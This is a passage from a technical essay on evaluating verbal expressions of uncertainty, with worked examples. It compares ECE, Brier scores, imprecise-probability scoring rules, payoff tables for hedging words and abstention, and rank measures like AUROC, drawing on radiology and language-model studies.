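Consider a speaker who answers every question with "maybe" and is right half the time. If the evaluator reads "maybe" as 50%, her ECE is zero. With Beta(2,2), whose height at s is 6s(1 − s), the result is different. All her answers have the same curve, so the share of right answers is 50% at every point on the scale, and

ECE = ∫ |0.5 − s| × 6s(1 − s) ds = 0.1875.

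Her score of 0.1875 is the lowest that any accuracy gives with this curve, so being right more or less often wouldn't improve it. The error comes entirely from the width of the curve. The method treats her confidence on each answer as a random draw from the curve, unrelated to whether that answer is right. Part of every "maybe" therefore counts as confidence near 20%. Half her answers there are still right, so the method counts a gap of about 30 points.

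The size of this penalty depends on which other phrases the speaker uses. The table compares four speakers, and adds Beta(1,4) for "unlikely" as the mirror image of the curve for "likely". Speakers who use two phrases use them equally often. The last column gives the average gap between the probability a reader takes a phrase to mean and how often the speaker is right when she uses it, assuming that readers' interpretations of each phrase follow its curve.

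| Phrases and share right | ECE, one number per phrase | ECE, whole curves | Average reader's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe" 50% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| "Likely" 80% | 0 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| "Likely" 80%, "unlikely" 20% | 0 | 0.083 | 0.131 |
| "Likely" 90%, "unlikely" 10% | 0.10 | 0.074 | 0.136 |

When each phrase is treated as a whole curve, the speaker with the lowest ECE is the one whose "likely" claims are right 90% of the time, although the mean of the phrase is 80%. The method pools all the phrases before it measures the gaps, so some of the weight of "likely" and some of the weight of "unlikely" fall in the same bins near 50%, where their errors partly cancel out. The errors don't cancel out for a reader, because she sees one phrase at a time.

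Wang and colleagues' Brier scores include a similar penalty when calculated from whole curves. They score a phrase by drawing numbers at random from its curve, which adds the curve's variance to the expected score. A speaker who always says "maybe" and is right half the time has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, compared with 0.25 if she always says "50%".

Counting vagueness as an error makes sense when the width of the curve represents disagreement among readers and the evaluator cares about all of them. If some patients take "maybe" to mean 20% and others 80%, a doctor who is right half the time has misled both groups, even though their average reading is accurate. For this purpose, the average of each reader's error is a better measure than the pooled ECE. The penalty also makes sense if the speaker knew the chance exactly and could have used a more precise phrase. Wang and colleagues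 contrast "maybe" with "exactly equal probability", which has the same centre but a much narrower curve. If that curve is Beta(20,20), a speaker who always uses the phrase and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.063.

The penalty is harder to defend when the width represents the speaker's own state of mind. She might say "maybe" both when she is 30% sure and when she is 70% sure, and be right 30% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. Her credences would be perfectly calibrated, but an evaluator who sees only the word would still give her 0.1875. If her evidence was too thin to support an exact credence, as Joyce thinks is common, a vague phrase was the right choice and the measure penalises her for it. An evaluator can separate the two kinds of error by also reporting the ECE with one number per phrase, which is zero for this speaker.

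### A measure that favours vagueness

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses the same ECE but interprets the width of a curve only as disagreement among readers. Its correction moves the mean of each curve towards the observed accuracy and leaves α + β unchanged, because there is no correct amount of disagreement to aim for. The paper also adds a score for single answers, Faithfulness Divergence, which measures how much readers would have to change their minds on learning whether the answer was right. Despite its name, the score doesn't compare the wording with the model's own confidence.

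To compute the score, the evaluator adds 1 to α if the answer was right, or to β if it was wrong. She then compares the new curve with the old one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and multiplies the result by α + β. This multiplication increases the penalty when readers agree. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers that readers would agree sounded confident averaged 2.93, while wrong answers on which readings varied widely averaged 0.49. Part of that difference arose because the second group also sounded less confident, at 66% on average compared with 81%.

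Faithfulness Divergence can therefore rank two phrases in the opposite order from the ECE. On a question where the speaker has an even chance of being right, "maybe", modeled as Beta(2,2), gets 0.44, and "exactly equal probability", modeled as Beta(20,20), gets 0.49. The vaguer phrase does slightly better here, although it did three times worse with the ECE.

The score also rewards speakers for understating their confidence. Suppose a speaker is right 90% of the time and can choose between two phrases that both have α + β = 10. A phrase with a mean of 90%, Beta(9,1), has an expected score of 0.42, while one with a mean of 75%, Beta(7.5,2.5), has an expected score of 0.28. Lower is better, so she scores better with the phrase that understates her accuracy. Faithfulness Divergence is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and training a model to minimise it could teach the model to hedge too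 much.

### What the radiology reports showed

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital, written between January and September 2023. The two scans in each pair were of the same patient and taken within 12 hours of each other. They treated the X-ray report as a prediction and the CT report as the truth, because a CT scan is three-dimensional and shows more detail. They took the curves for the phrases from the survey of 142 radiologists.

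A language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted each condition and its confidence phrase from the reports. On about 150 reports that the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right 97% of the time for X-rays and 91% for CT scans. The CT reports served as the truth, but they contain hedges too. When a CT finding was hedged, the researchers used the share of the phrase's curve above 50% in place of 1 (present) or 0 (absent). For example, a CT finding marked "maybe" with the curve Beta(2,2) would count as 0.5.

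Calibration varied by condition and by radiologist. The radiologists were generally underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. Overall, findings they marked with weak phrases such as "possibly" were present more often than the phrases implied, and findings marked with strong phrases such as "likely" were present less often. Wang and colleagues note that this fits earlier research on how people perceive probabilities.

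The method could have produced part of that last pattern. In the table of four speakers, one is right about 80% of her "likely" claims and 20% of her "unlikely" claims, which matches the means of those phrases. Yet her calibration curve starts at 20% where the scale is at 0%, and ends at 80% where the scale is at 100%, so she seems underconfident at the low end and overconfident at the high end. An evaluator would need to compare how often claims with each phrase were right with the mean of that phrase's curve to find out how much of the radiologists' pattern is real. The differences between conditions are more convincing, as long as the radiologists used a similar mix of phrases for each condition.

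### Advice on which phrases to change

If a forecaster says "80%" too often, an evaluator can advise her to say "70%" instead. A small shift in a beta distribution can't be turned into similar advice, because nobody knows which phrase corresponds to Beta(2, 2.2). Wang and colleagues therefore keep the existing phrases and work out which ones the speaker should replace with others.

Wang and colleagues use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. The score for changing phrase k to phrase l is the resulting change in ECE, divided by the share of answers that use phrase k. A change that lowers ECE has a negative score. The method then searches for the plan with the lowest total score, adding a penalty for changing how often each phrase occurs overall. If the plan moves 30% of the answers marked "likely" to "maybe", the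 advice is to replace 30% of the uses of "likely" with "maybe". They chose settings that discourage such splits, so most of the advice applies to every use of a phrase.

For edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, the method's advice to radiologists was to write "may" instead of "present" and "likely". On reports set aside for testing, changes of this kind improved both the Brier score and a version of the ECE that excludes completely confident findings. Wang and colleagues only simulated these changes, though, and have not tested whether radiologists would accept the advice or could follow it.

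Following the plan could also make the reports less useful. If a radiologist replaces every "likely" with "may", her readers can no longer tell the findings she thought likely from those she was less sure of. If she replaces only 30% of them, the plan doesn't specify which ones, and choosing at random would also blur the difference between the two phrases. Wang and colleagues warn against plans that would turn every "present" into "maybe", so they include the penalty for changing the overall mix of phrases. The method can correct how a radiologist words her confidence, but to improve her discrimination she has to read the X-rays more accurately.

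### Words against numbers in language models

Wang and colleagues also tested language models on SciQ and TruthfulQA, two of the question sets that Tian and colleagues had used. In one prompt they asked for an answer and a probability, and in another for an answer and one of 12 phrases from "impossible" to "definitely". GPT-4o had written the phrases and their curves. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. The table shows results for the three largest, before any correction.

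| Model | ECE on SciQ, numbers | ECE on SciQ, phrases | ECE on TruthfulQA, numbers | ECE on TruthfulQA, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Phrases had the lower error in all six comparisons, usually by a wide margin. But for these figures, Wang and colleagues replaced each phrase with the mean of its curve to compare it fairly with a number. The results are therefore evidence about GPT-4o's list of phrases and their means, and would be the same if the curves had no width.

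The choice of list made a large difference. In a separate comparison that used whole curves, GPT-4o's ECE on SciQ was 0.11 with its own list, but 0.20 with phrases and curves from the University of Illinois survey. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.26 and 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better with GPT-4o's list on both sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that letting a model propose its own phrases and meanings works better than using people's. The penalty for vagueness may explain part of the difference, since curves fitted to many people's answers may well be wider than those a model proposes. The low errors also do not show that readers share GPT-4o's definitions.

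The psychologists Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick had tried a similar approach with people in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments* (1993). They let each analyst choose a small vocabulary and set its scale, then compared the results with numerical judgments. In Wang and colleagues' main test, only GPT-4o used its own vocabulary, which the Claude and Gemini models also had to use.

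The results seem to contradict Tian and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that models express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. Much of the disagreement disappears when the prompts match. Tian and colleagues often got their best numbers from a prompt that asked for several guesses, which Wang and colleagues didn't try. With a single guess and survey values for the phrases, Tian and colleagues also found that phrases had a lower error than numbers in four of their five chatbots on SciQ and three of the five on TruthfulQA. Numbers did better in four of the five on TriviaQA, which Wang and colleagues left out. The larger advantage for phrases in the later study is probably due in large part to GPT-4o's list.

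Other comparisons are inconclusive. Tao and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's hedges beat its stated numbers on NQ-Open, but they had trained the model to hedge and hadn't trained it to state numbers. Ulmer and colleagues measured numbers by ECE and words by Yule's Y, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1. They didn't have to translate the words into numbers, but the two results are on different scales.

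Simple corrections removed most of the difference that Wang and colleagues found between words and numbers. They used half the questions to fit Platt scaling, a two-parameter adjustment that can shift and stretch a model's confidence levels, and tested it on the other half. The Brier scores for words and numbers were then within 0.02 of each other for all three models on both question sets. Optimal transport did about as well on phrases as Platt scaling and other standard corrections. It cut GPT-4o's error on TruthfulQA from 0.22 to 0.10 but raised its already small error on SciQ from 0.07 to 0.08.

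On TruthfulQA, neither numbers nor phrases were very informative about GPT-4o's accuracy, even after correction. GPT-4o answered 30% of the questions correctly when it gave numbers and 35% when it gave phrases. A forecaster who always stated those base rates would have Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.23. GPT-4o's corrected score was 0.20 in both cases.

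## Scoring a phrase as a range of probabilities

The US intelligence codebook defines "likely" as 55–80%. Replacing that range with its midpoint, 67.5%, adds precision the codebook doesn't give, so an evaluator may prefer to score the range itself. Whether that is possible depends on what the range describes. It may describe the belief of a speaker who has no exact credence and means only that the chance is somewhere between 55% and 80%. In that case, a theorem rules out any score that rewards honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest numbers. Or the range may describe a rule that speakers should say "likely" when their exact credence is between 55% and 80%. A small table of payoffs is then enough to reward speakers for following the rule.

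### Why no single score rewards every honest range

Suppose a forecaster can report any range she likes, such as 60–80% for rain. A strictly proper score would make her honest range the only best report. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no score can do this for every range if it meets three conditions:

1. The penalty is a single real number that depends only on the reported range and on whether it rains.
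2. The penalty is continuous, so a tiny change in either end of the range never makes it jump.
3. If one report's penalty is no higher than another's, rain or shine, the forecaster accepts it as a substitute for the other.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, prove that a strictly proper score must give every range a different penalty for rain. If two different ranges had the same penalty for rain, one of them would do at least as well as the other if it stayed dry, and so at least as well in any weather. A forecaster whose honest range was the other one would then have no reason to report it.

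No continuous score can give every range a different penalty, because a range has two ends that can move separately, while a penalty is a single number. For example, a range can change from 20–60% to 20–70%, then to 30–70%, then to 30–60%, and finally back to 20–60%. The penalty changes smoothly along the way and returns to its starting value. If it rises during one part of this sequence, it has to fall during another, so two different ranges get the same penalty.

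One way to adapt the Brier score to a range is to score whichever end is closer to the truth, so that a report from l to u has a penalty of (1 − u)² if it rains and l² if it doesn't. But then 0–100% always has a penalty of zero, so the least informative report gets the best possible score. Seidenfeld and colleagues add the width of the range to the penalty to prevent this. The table shows the result, along with a milder version that adds a quarter of the width. All the penalties in the table are the same whether or not it rains.

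| Report | Penalty with the full width | Penalty with a quarter of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25–75% | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 0–100% | 1 | 0.25 |

If the score penalizes a range by its full width, a forecaster whose honest range is 25–75% does better by reporting exactly 50%, but if the penalty is only a quarter of the width, a forecaster who is exactly 50% sure does better by reporting 25–75%. Changing the weight on width only changes which forecasters gain by misreporting.

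Seidenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by using two penalties instead of one. The penalty for the lower end, x, is (1 − x)² if it rains and 1 + x² if it doesn't. The penalty for the upper end, y, is 1 + (1 − y)² if it rains and y² if it doesn't. The added 1 doesn't change the best report for someone with an exact credence, because it is the same whatever she reports. But it does affect a cautious forecaster who has a range and judges each report by its worst expected penalty. For the lower end, dry weather brings the larger penalty, so her worst case is the lowest chance of rain in her range. If her range is 60–80%, her best choice of x is therefore 60%. For the upper end, rain brings the larger penalty, so her worst case is the highest chance of rain and her best choice of y is 80%.

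The two penalties have to stay separate. Their sum is 2 for a report of 0–100% but only 1.5 for a report of exactly 50%, whatever the weather turns out to be, so a forecaster with no idea of the probability would do better to report 50%. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore rank reports by one penalty and use the other only to break ties. This rewards an honest range, but it is a poor way to compare two language models. Their average penalties for the lower end will almost never tie, so the upper ends would almost never affect the ranking. An evaluator could instead publish both averages and accept that each model may score better on one of them.

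### The argument against Joyce

Joyce holds that accuracy makes credences rational, and that credences should be ranges when evidence is thin. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the theorem to argue that he can't keep both views along with the rest of his theory. They treat the penalty as a measure of a belief's inaccuracy and add strict immodesty, a principle Joyce defends. Under this principle, someone with a rational belief must regard it as the only belief that is rational for her, as far as accuracy goes. This is strict propriety restated as a rule about belief, so by the theorem, no continuous, single-number measure of inaccuracy can satisfy it once ranges count as beliefs.

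Dropping the requirement that the measure be continuous doesn't help much. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that the measure would then have to jump somewhere in every region of ranges, however small, and nobody has a good reason to want that. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

Joyce told them that he would give up the single number for inaccuracy. If a credence is indeterminate, its distance from the truth may be indeterminate too. For a true claim, a credence of 1/3 to 2/3 would have every Brier penalty from 1/9 to 4/9. They reply that the same reasoning would also count against single numbers for exact credences, because someone may be right about the weather in Seattle and wrong about the location of Munich, and how to combine the two into one degree of inaccuracy depends on her interests. This isn't fully convincing, since being unsure how to combine two exact penalties is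 different from having no exact penalty for a single claim. Their stronger reply is that the accuracy arguments for obeying the laws of probability compare single penalties, so Joyce could keep those arguments for exact credences but not for the ranges that he thinks thin evidence requires.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would rather weaken strict immodesty. In their version, a rational person must regard her own belief as rational but may regard others as equally good. They add some modest requirements, such as that one range is more accurate than another if it lies wholly closer to the truth. They prove that any measure meeting these requirements gives each range the same penalty as one exact credence inside it, whether the claim is true or false. The argument is similar to the earlier one. If the claim is true, the penalty for a range is between the penalties for its two ends, so it equals the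 penalty for some exact credence in between. The same holds if the claim is false. If these two credences differed, any credence between them would have a lower penalty than the range in both cases or a higher penalty in both, and the requirements rule out both possibilities.

The midpoint is one such exact credence. Wheeler (2015), in *Philosophical Foundations of Imprecise Probability*, points out that 0–100% then gets the same penalty as exactly 50%, which makes the measure useless for learning what a forecaster thinks. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think the width of a range reflects the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy. In their example, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton-chop whiskers, and another man believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president had them. They are equally accurate on this point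 despite having very different evidence.

The result means that a range score of this kind is the same as translating each phrase into one number. An evaluator would again have to choose a single figure between 55% and 80% for "likely".

### Scores that reward some ranges

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, accepts the theorem and develops scores that work without being strictly proper. He describes a belief by the bets that someone holding it would accept. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains. Someone whose range for rain is 60–80% would buy the ticket for up to 60 pence and sell it for 80 pence or more. If it rains, she would have made two kinds of error, selling some tickets at a loss and refusing to buy others that would have made a profit. Narrowing the range leads to more bad bets but fewer missed opportunities. Konek's penalty adds up both kinds of error, and the evaluator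 can weight them differently.

The weights determine which ranges do well. If the score covers only tickets of this kind, at every price from nothing to £1, and both kinds of error have equal weight, exact credences do best. If a bad bet instead counts three times as much as a missed opportunity, a forecaster with an exact credence of 50% does best by reporting 25–75%, and one with a credence of 70% by reporting about 44–88%. Each choice of weights therefore rewards one width at each level of confidence. Konek hopes to show that every coherent belief of this kind does well under some suitable score. So far he has a construction for three possible outcomes, and it depends partly on two conjectures he hasn't proved.

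He also argues that misreporting isn't always harmful. An expert who is too afraid of being wrong may hold ranges too wide to be useful, and a score that leads her to report narrower ones could bring out information she would otherwise withhold. Public health officials might instead prefer forecasts that are more cautious than the experts themselves. That is reasonable for someone who needs to make decisions, but an evaluator who uses such a score can't treat a model's reported range as a measure of its uncertainty, because the weights have influenced the range's width.

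Konek's example of a range score in practical use comes from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, to which teams of modellers sent ranges for quantities such as hospital admissions. The Delphi group, which ran the hub, set the penalty for each range at its width plus 2/α times the distance by which the true figure fell outside it. With α = 0.2, a forecast of 1,000 to 1,400 admissions when the true number is 1,500 gets a penalty of 400 + 10 × 100 = 1,400. By November 2021, the group was using a weighted average of these scores to choose the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks for its combined forecast.

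This score works for admissions because the true number can fall anywhere on the scale. A team that assigns an exact probability to each number does best by reporting a range that leaves out a probability of α/2 at each end. But an evaluator can't use this score for "It will probably rain", because the truth is either 0 or 1. With α = 0.5, anyone whose credence is between 25% and 75% would minimize their expected penalty by reporting 0–100%.

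### Scoring the decisions a range leads to

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue that we can judge a range only in relation to the data and to a decision. In their main model, the range describes the world rather than the forecaster's state of mind, as with a coin whose bias changes from one toss to the next. They score a forecast by the loss that results when someone acts on it. They assume this person prepares for the worst probability in the range, and they judge the forecast by its worst average loss.

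Suppose the chance of rain varies between 20% and 50%, getting wet is a loss of 10, and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 4.5. Someone who knows the range takes the umbrella, because going without it could mean an average loss of 5. Someone who hears that the chance is exactly 40% expects to lose only 4 without the umbrella, so she leaves it at home. Her average loss could be as high as 5, so the range led to the better decision. If carrying the umbrella is a loss of only 3, both people take it, and the two forecasts score the same.

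Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the true range never scores worse than any other forecast. For any one decision, though, an exact number can match at least one range. A range has the advantage when the forecaster doesn't know which decisions people will face. In the umbrella example, a forecast of exactly 50% would do as well as the range at any price, but it would mislead a gardener who loses 10 if her plants stay dry and can water them for 6. She would expect to lose 5 by not watering, although her true expected loss could be 8. Any forecast that differs from the true range does strictly worse than it on at least one decision.

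They also found that the range with the best score may not be calibrated. By their definition, a forecast is calibrated if the loss it predicts matches the worst average loss that follows. With exact probabilities, the forecast with the best score is also calibrated, but with ranges an evaluator may have to choose between the best score and calibration.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the impossibility to the forecaster's indecision. One report may look best if the chance of rain is 60% and another if it is 80%, and a forecaster whose range includes both can't tell from it which to choose. They prove that only a constant score, which rewards all reports equally, can make an honest report at least as good as every other at every probability in the range. They propose that the decision maker tell the forecaster in advance how he will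 resolve such indecision, for example by averaging the expected results over the range or by looking at the worst one. She can then use the same rule to compare her possible reports, and her reward is a share of what he gains from his decision.

If the decision maker announces a single rule for acting on a range, a forecaster can't do better by lying, but she may do just as well. For example, if he acts on the midpoint, 60–80% and 50–90% lead to the same decision and the same reward. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem affects every rule that respects unanimity, meaning that it prefers one option to another if the first is better at every probability in the range. Their solution is for the decision maker to announce only how likely he is to use each rule, then draw one at random after he has the forecast. He might act on a point one tenth of the way up the range, or nine tenths.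 If the forecaster misreports either end, almost every draw leads him to act on the wrong point.

This avoids the theorem only if the forecaster reasons in a particular way. Suppose the decision maker draws a point at random from the reported range, with every point equally likely, and uses the Brier score. A forecaster who has no idea whether it will rain, and honestly reports 0–100%, has an average penalty of 1/3 in either case. If she reports exactly 50%, her penalty is 1/4 in either case. Singh and colleagues get the opposite result because they assume that she judges each draw by the matching point in her own range, so the draw determines her credence as well as his decision. On that assumption, her expected penalty is 1/6 for honesty and 1/4 for reporting 50%. A forecaster who instead compares the average penalties with and without rain will report 50%.

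### A payoff table for words

These difficulties disappear if the speaker has an exact credence and chooses from a short list of words. The evaluator shows her this table in advance. It lists rewards instead of penalties, so higher numbers are better.

| Word | Payoff if true | Payoff if false | Best word for credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 0 | 0 | below 30% |
| "Even" | 7 | −3 | from 30% to 60% |
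| "Probably" | 11 | −9 | from 60% to 90% |
| "Almost certain" | 12 | −18 | above 90% |

A speaker with credence p who says "probably" has an expected score of 11p − 9(1 − p) = 20p − 9. The expected score is 10p − 3 for "even", 30p − 18 for "almost certain" and always 0 for "unlikely". At a credence of 75%, the expected score is 6 for "probably", 4.5 for both "even" and "almost certain", and 0 for "unlikely". The best word changes at credences of 30%, 60% and 90%, where neighbouring words have the same expected score.

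The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because the speaker has one number in mind instead of two, and words don't vary continuously. The table also doesn't have to distinguish a speaker who is 65% confident from one who is 85% confident, since "probably" is the honest word for both. The evaluator treats the word as a range, so it never has to choose a number within it.

The table also removes the incentive that midpoint scoring gave the analyst who was 79% confident to say "very likely" when the codebook calls for "likely". Under the Brier score, the best phrase changes from "likely" to "very likely" at 77.5%, halfway between their midpoints. With a payoff table, the evaluator can set the change at 80%, the boundary on the US scale.

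An evaluator can also check calibration without midpoints. If a speaker's credences are calibrated and she uses the words as the table intends, between 60% and 90% of her "probably" claims will be true, apart from chance variation. If only 40% are true, something is wrong. If 70% are true, she may still have misused the word by saying "probably" both when she was 45% sure and when she was 95% sure, with the errors cancelling out.

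The table works for some speakers without exact credences. If a speaker's range is 65–85%, "probably" is the best word at every point in it. If her range is 50–70%, "even" is best at the bottom and "probably" at the top, and she can't choose between them from the payoffs alone. The worst case is a speaker with no idea, whose range is 0–100%. If she plays safe and picks the word whose lowest payoff is highest, she will say "unlikely", because it is the only word that can't lose points. Suppose the evaluator then adds 5 to every payoff in the "false" column. This adjustment has nothing to do with confidence and gives speakers with exact credences no reason to switch words, but the cautious speaker now says "even", which guarantees her at least 2 points.

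### From cutpoints to payoffs

An evaluator can build such a table for any list of words, as long as each word covers one unbroken stretch of credences. She first chooses the cutpoints where the best word should change, which are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the example. She then gives each cutpoint c a positive weight w. Moving up to the word above a cutpoint adds w(1 − c) to the payoff if the claim is true and subtracts wc if it is false. For a speaker with credence p, the expected gain from moving up is

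pw(1 − c) − (1 − p)wc = w(p − c).

This is positive if her credence is above the cutpoint and negative if it is below, so she does best by moving past every cutpoint below her credence and then stopping. With a weight of 10 on each cutpoint, the first step adds 7 if the claim is true and −3 if it is false, the second adds 4 or −6, and the third adds 1 or −9. Starting from a payoff of 0 for "unlikely", these steps add up to the payoffs in the table.

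The Brier score has the same structure. According to a theorem that Mark Schervish proved in 1989, which Seidenfeld and colleagues use in their own proof, every proper score for a single event spreads weight over possible cutpoints between 0 and 1. The penalty for a stated probability x is

- ∫ (1 − c) λ(dc), from x to 1, if the claim is true
- ∫ c λ(dc), from 0 to x, if the claim is false

apart from constants that don't affect which report is best. Here λ is the distribution of weight over the cutpoints. A speaker therefore pays for the cutpoints she failed to pass if the claim is true, and for those she passed if it is false. Spreading the weight evenly with a density of 2 gives (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score. Putting all the weight on three points gives the table of words, except that it states penalties as losses from the best possible result.

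A longer list of words brings the penalties closer to those for stated numbers. With nine cutpoints, at every 10% from 10% to 90%, and a weight of 0.2 on each, the word for 70–80% has a penalty of 0.06 if the claim is true and 0.56 if it is false. The Brier penalties for a stated 75% are 0.0625 and 0.5625. Scoring ten well-chosen words is therefore almost the same as scoring numbers, provided the speaker knows the cutpoints.

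The weights don't affect which word is best for a speaker, but they can change which of two speakers scores higher. Suppose one model always says "probably" and is right on 70% of the questions, while another always says "almost certain" and is right on 80%. With equal weights of 10, the first scores 5 points per question and the second scores 6. If the evaluator raises the weight on the 90% cutpoint to 30, the second model scores only 4, less than the first. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), the philosopher Ben Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to argue that the right score for someone depends on the decisions she expects to face. On this view, an evaluator should put a heavy weight on the 90% cutpoint if people will use the model's answers for decisions that make sense only above that level of confidence.

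For some lists of words, no payoff table can make the truthful word the speaker's best choice. Suppose she is meant to say "I'm sure one way or the other" when her credence is below 10% or above 90%, and "I'm unsure" in between. The expected payoff of each answer is a straight line in p, so if the first answer has the higher expected payoff at both ends of the scale, it also has the higher one in the middle. *Eliciting Truthful Answers to Multiple-Choice Questions* (Lambert and Shoham, 2009) identifies which sets of answers an evaluator can reward so that telling the truth is best, for any number of possible outcomes. For a single event, each answer must cover one unbroken stretch of the scale.

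### Declining to answer

A model that can either answer or say "I don't know" has a list of two options, and the same method applies with a single cutpoint. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose stating the cutpoint in the instructions for a test, as a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected payoff for answering is

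p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if the model's credence p is above t. In the general rule, this is a cutpoint at t with a weight of 1/(1 − t). A wrong answer costs 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

They object that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". That puts the cutpoint at zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. With a stated target, a model that is 64% sure should answer if the target is 50%, because its expected score is 0.28 points, but not if the target is 75%, because its expected score is −0.44.

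An evaluator can also ask the same question with several targets. If a model answers at 60% and declines at 70%, its behaviour fits a credence between the two, even though it hasn't stated one. But this assumes that the model uses its confidence to earn points, which the models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* did not do. If a model ignores the payoffs, an evaluator can't infer its credence from its choices, and its score depends on how well it follows the rules of the test as well as on how accurately it judges its own answers.

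When hedging is allowed, the model can answer plainly, hedge its answer, or decline. With cutpoints at 50% and 80% and a weight of 10 on each, a hedged answer scores 5 if it is right and −5 if it is wrong, while a plain answer scores 7 or −13. Declining still scores 0. With any pair of cutpoints, the scores rank the five possible results in the same order as OpenAI's first Model Spec does. The cutpoints also determine how unsure the model should be before it hedges, which the ranking doesn't specify.

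### Who supplies the numbers

The evaluator has to choose several numbers even though the speaker states none, and her choices can change the verdict. Suppose 70% of a model's "probably" claims are true. With the original table, the model averages 5 points per claim, compared with 4 for "even" and 3 for "almost certain", so "probably" was the right word. If the evaluator moves the cutpoint between "even" and "probably" from 60% to 75%, "probably" scores 9.5 when the claim is true and −10.5 when it is false. The model then averages only 3.5, less than the 4 it would have averaged with "even", so the same claims now count as overconfident. Translating "probably" into a single number causes the same kind of problem.

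Still, the evaluator assumes less when she chooses cutpoints than when she assigns each word a number. A codebook with one number per word already implies cutpoints, because under the Brier score the best word changes halfway between neighbouring numbers. But cutpoints don't always imply a codebook. To reproduce the payoff table from Brier penalties, a codebook would need numbers 30 points apart, from 15% for "unlikely" to 105% for "almost certain". Since a probability can't exceed 100%, no codebook could produce this table, which scores the words without giving each one a probability.

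As with a codebook, the cutpoints are easiest to justify when the evaluator announces them before the model answers. If she applies the table to answers the model has already given, she is testing whether its ordinary usage matches her cutpoints. A low score could then mean that the model misjudged its chances, or only that it uses "probably" for a different range of probabilities.

A speaker can use the table without thinking in percentages. To choose between "even" and "probably", she can ask whether she is more confident in the claim than in drawing a black ball from an urn in which 60 of the 100 balls are black. She doesn't need an exact credence to make that comparison. But if Keynes was right, some people can't make it, like the walker who sees a high barometer and black clouds. Such a person's choice between the two words would be arbitrary, but the evaluator would still score it as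 if it expressed a degree of confidence.

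## Using only the order of confidence

Even a payoff table for words needs numerical cutpoints, which the evaluator has to choose. She can avoid choosing numbers by assuming only that some phrases express more confidence than others, for example that "almost certainly" is stronger than "probably". She can then test whether a model is right more often when it uses the stronger phrase (discrimination), but not whether it is right often enough when it says "almost certainly" (calibration).

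### Three measures for one table

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and hedges 40 of its answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Hedged | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The unhedged answers are right 30 percentage points more often. With so few answers, the true difference is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 48 points), but it is very unlikely to be zero.

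To find the AUROC, the evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one. The table has 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which make 2,176 pairs. In 960 of these pairs (48 × 20), the right answer is unhedged and the wrong one is hedged. In 240 pairs (20 × 12), the reverse is true. The remaining 976 are ties, each of which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (960 + 488) / 2,176, or about 0.67.

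Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the answers that remain after the evaluator discards the least confident ones. It is 68% for all 100 answers and 80% for the 60 unhedged ones. If she keeps 80 answers, she has to pick 20 of the hedged ones at random, so she can expect 58 of the 80 to be right, or 72.5%. Researchers often average selective accuracy over every share of answers they could keep. This average is called the area under the selective accuracy curve, and it is 0.77 for this table. It would be 0.68 if the model worded all its answers alike, and 0.94 if it hedged exactly the 32 wrong ones.

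This area depends on the quality of both the answers and the confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and never hedges has an area of 0.90, even though its wording doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. The measure suits a user who wants to know how many reliable answers she will get, but AUROC is better for judging the confidence alone.

Ulmer and colleagues use Yule's Y, which the statistician Udny Yule described in 1912. Let a and b be the numbers of right and wrong unhedged answers, and c and d the numbers of right and wrong hedged answers. Then

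Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc)),

which is 1/3 for the table. Y depends only on the ratio between two odds. The odds of being right are 4 to 1 for unhedged answers and 1 to 1 for hedged ones, so the ratio is 4. Its square root is 2, and (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) is 1/3. A value of 0 means that both kinds of answer are right equally often, and a negative value means that the hedged ones are right more often.

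Y and AUROC can disagree sharply, as the last row of this table shows.

| Unhedged, right and wrong | Hedged, right and wrong | Yule's Y | AUROC | Area under selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
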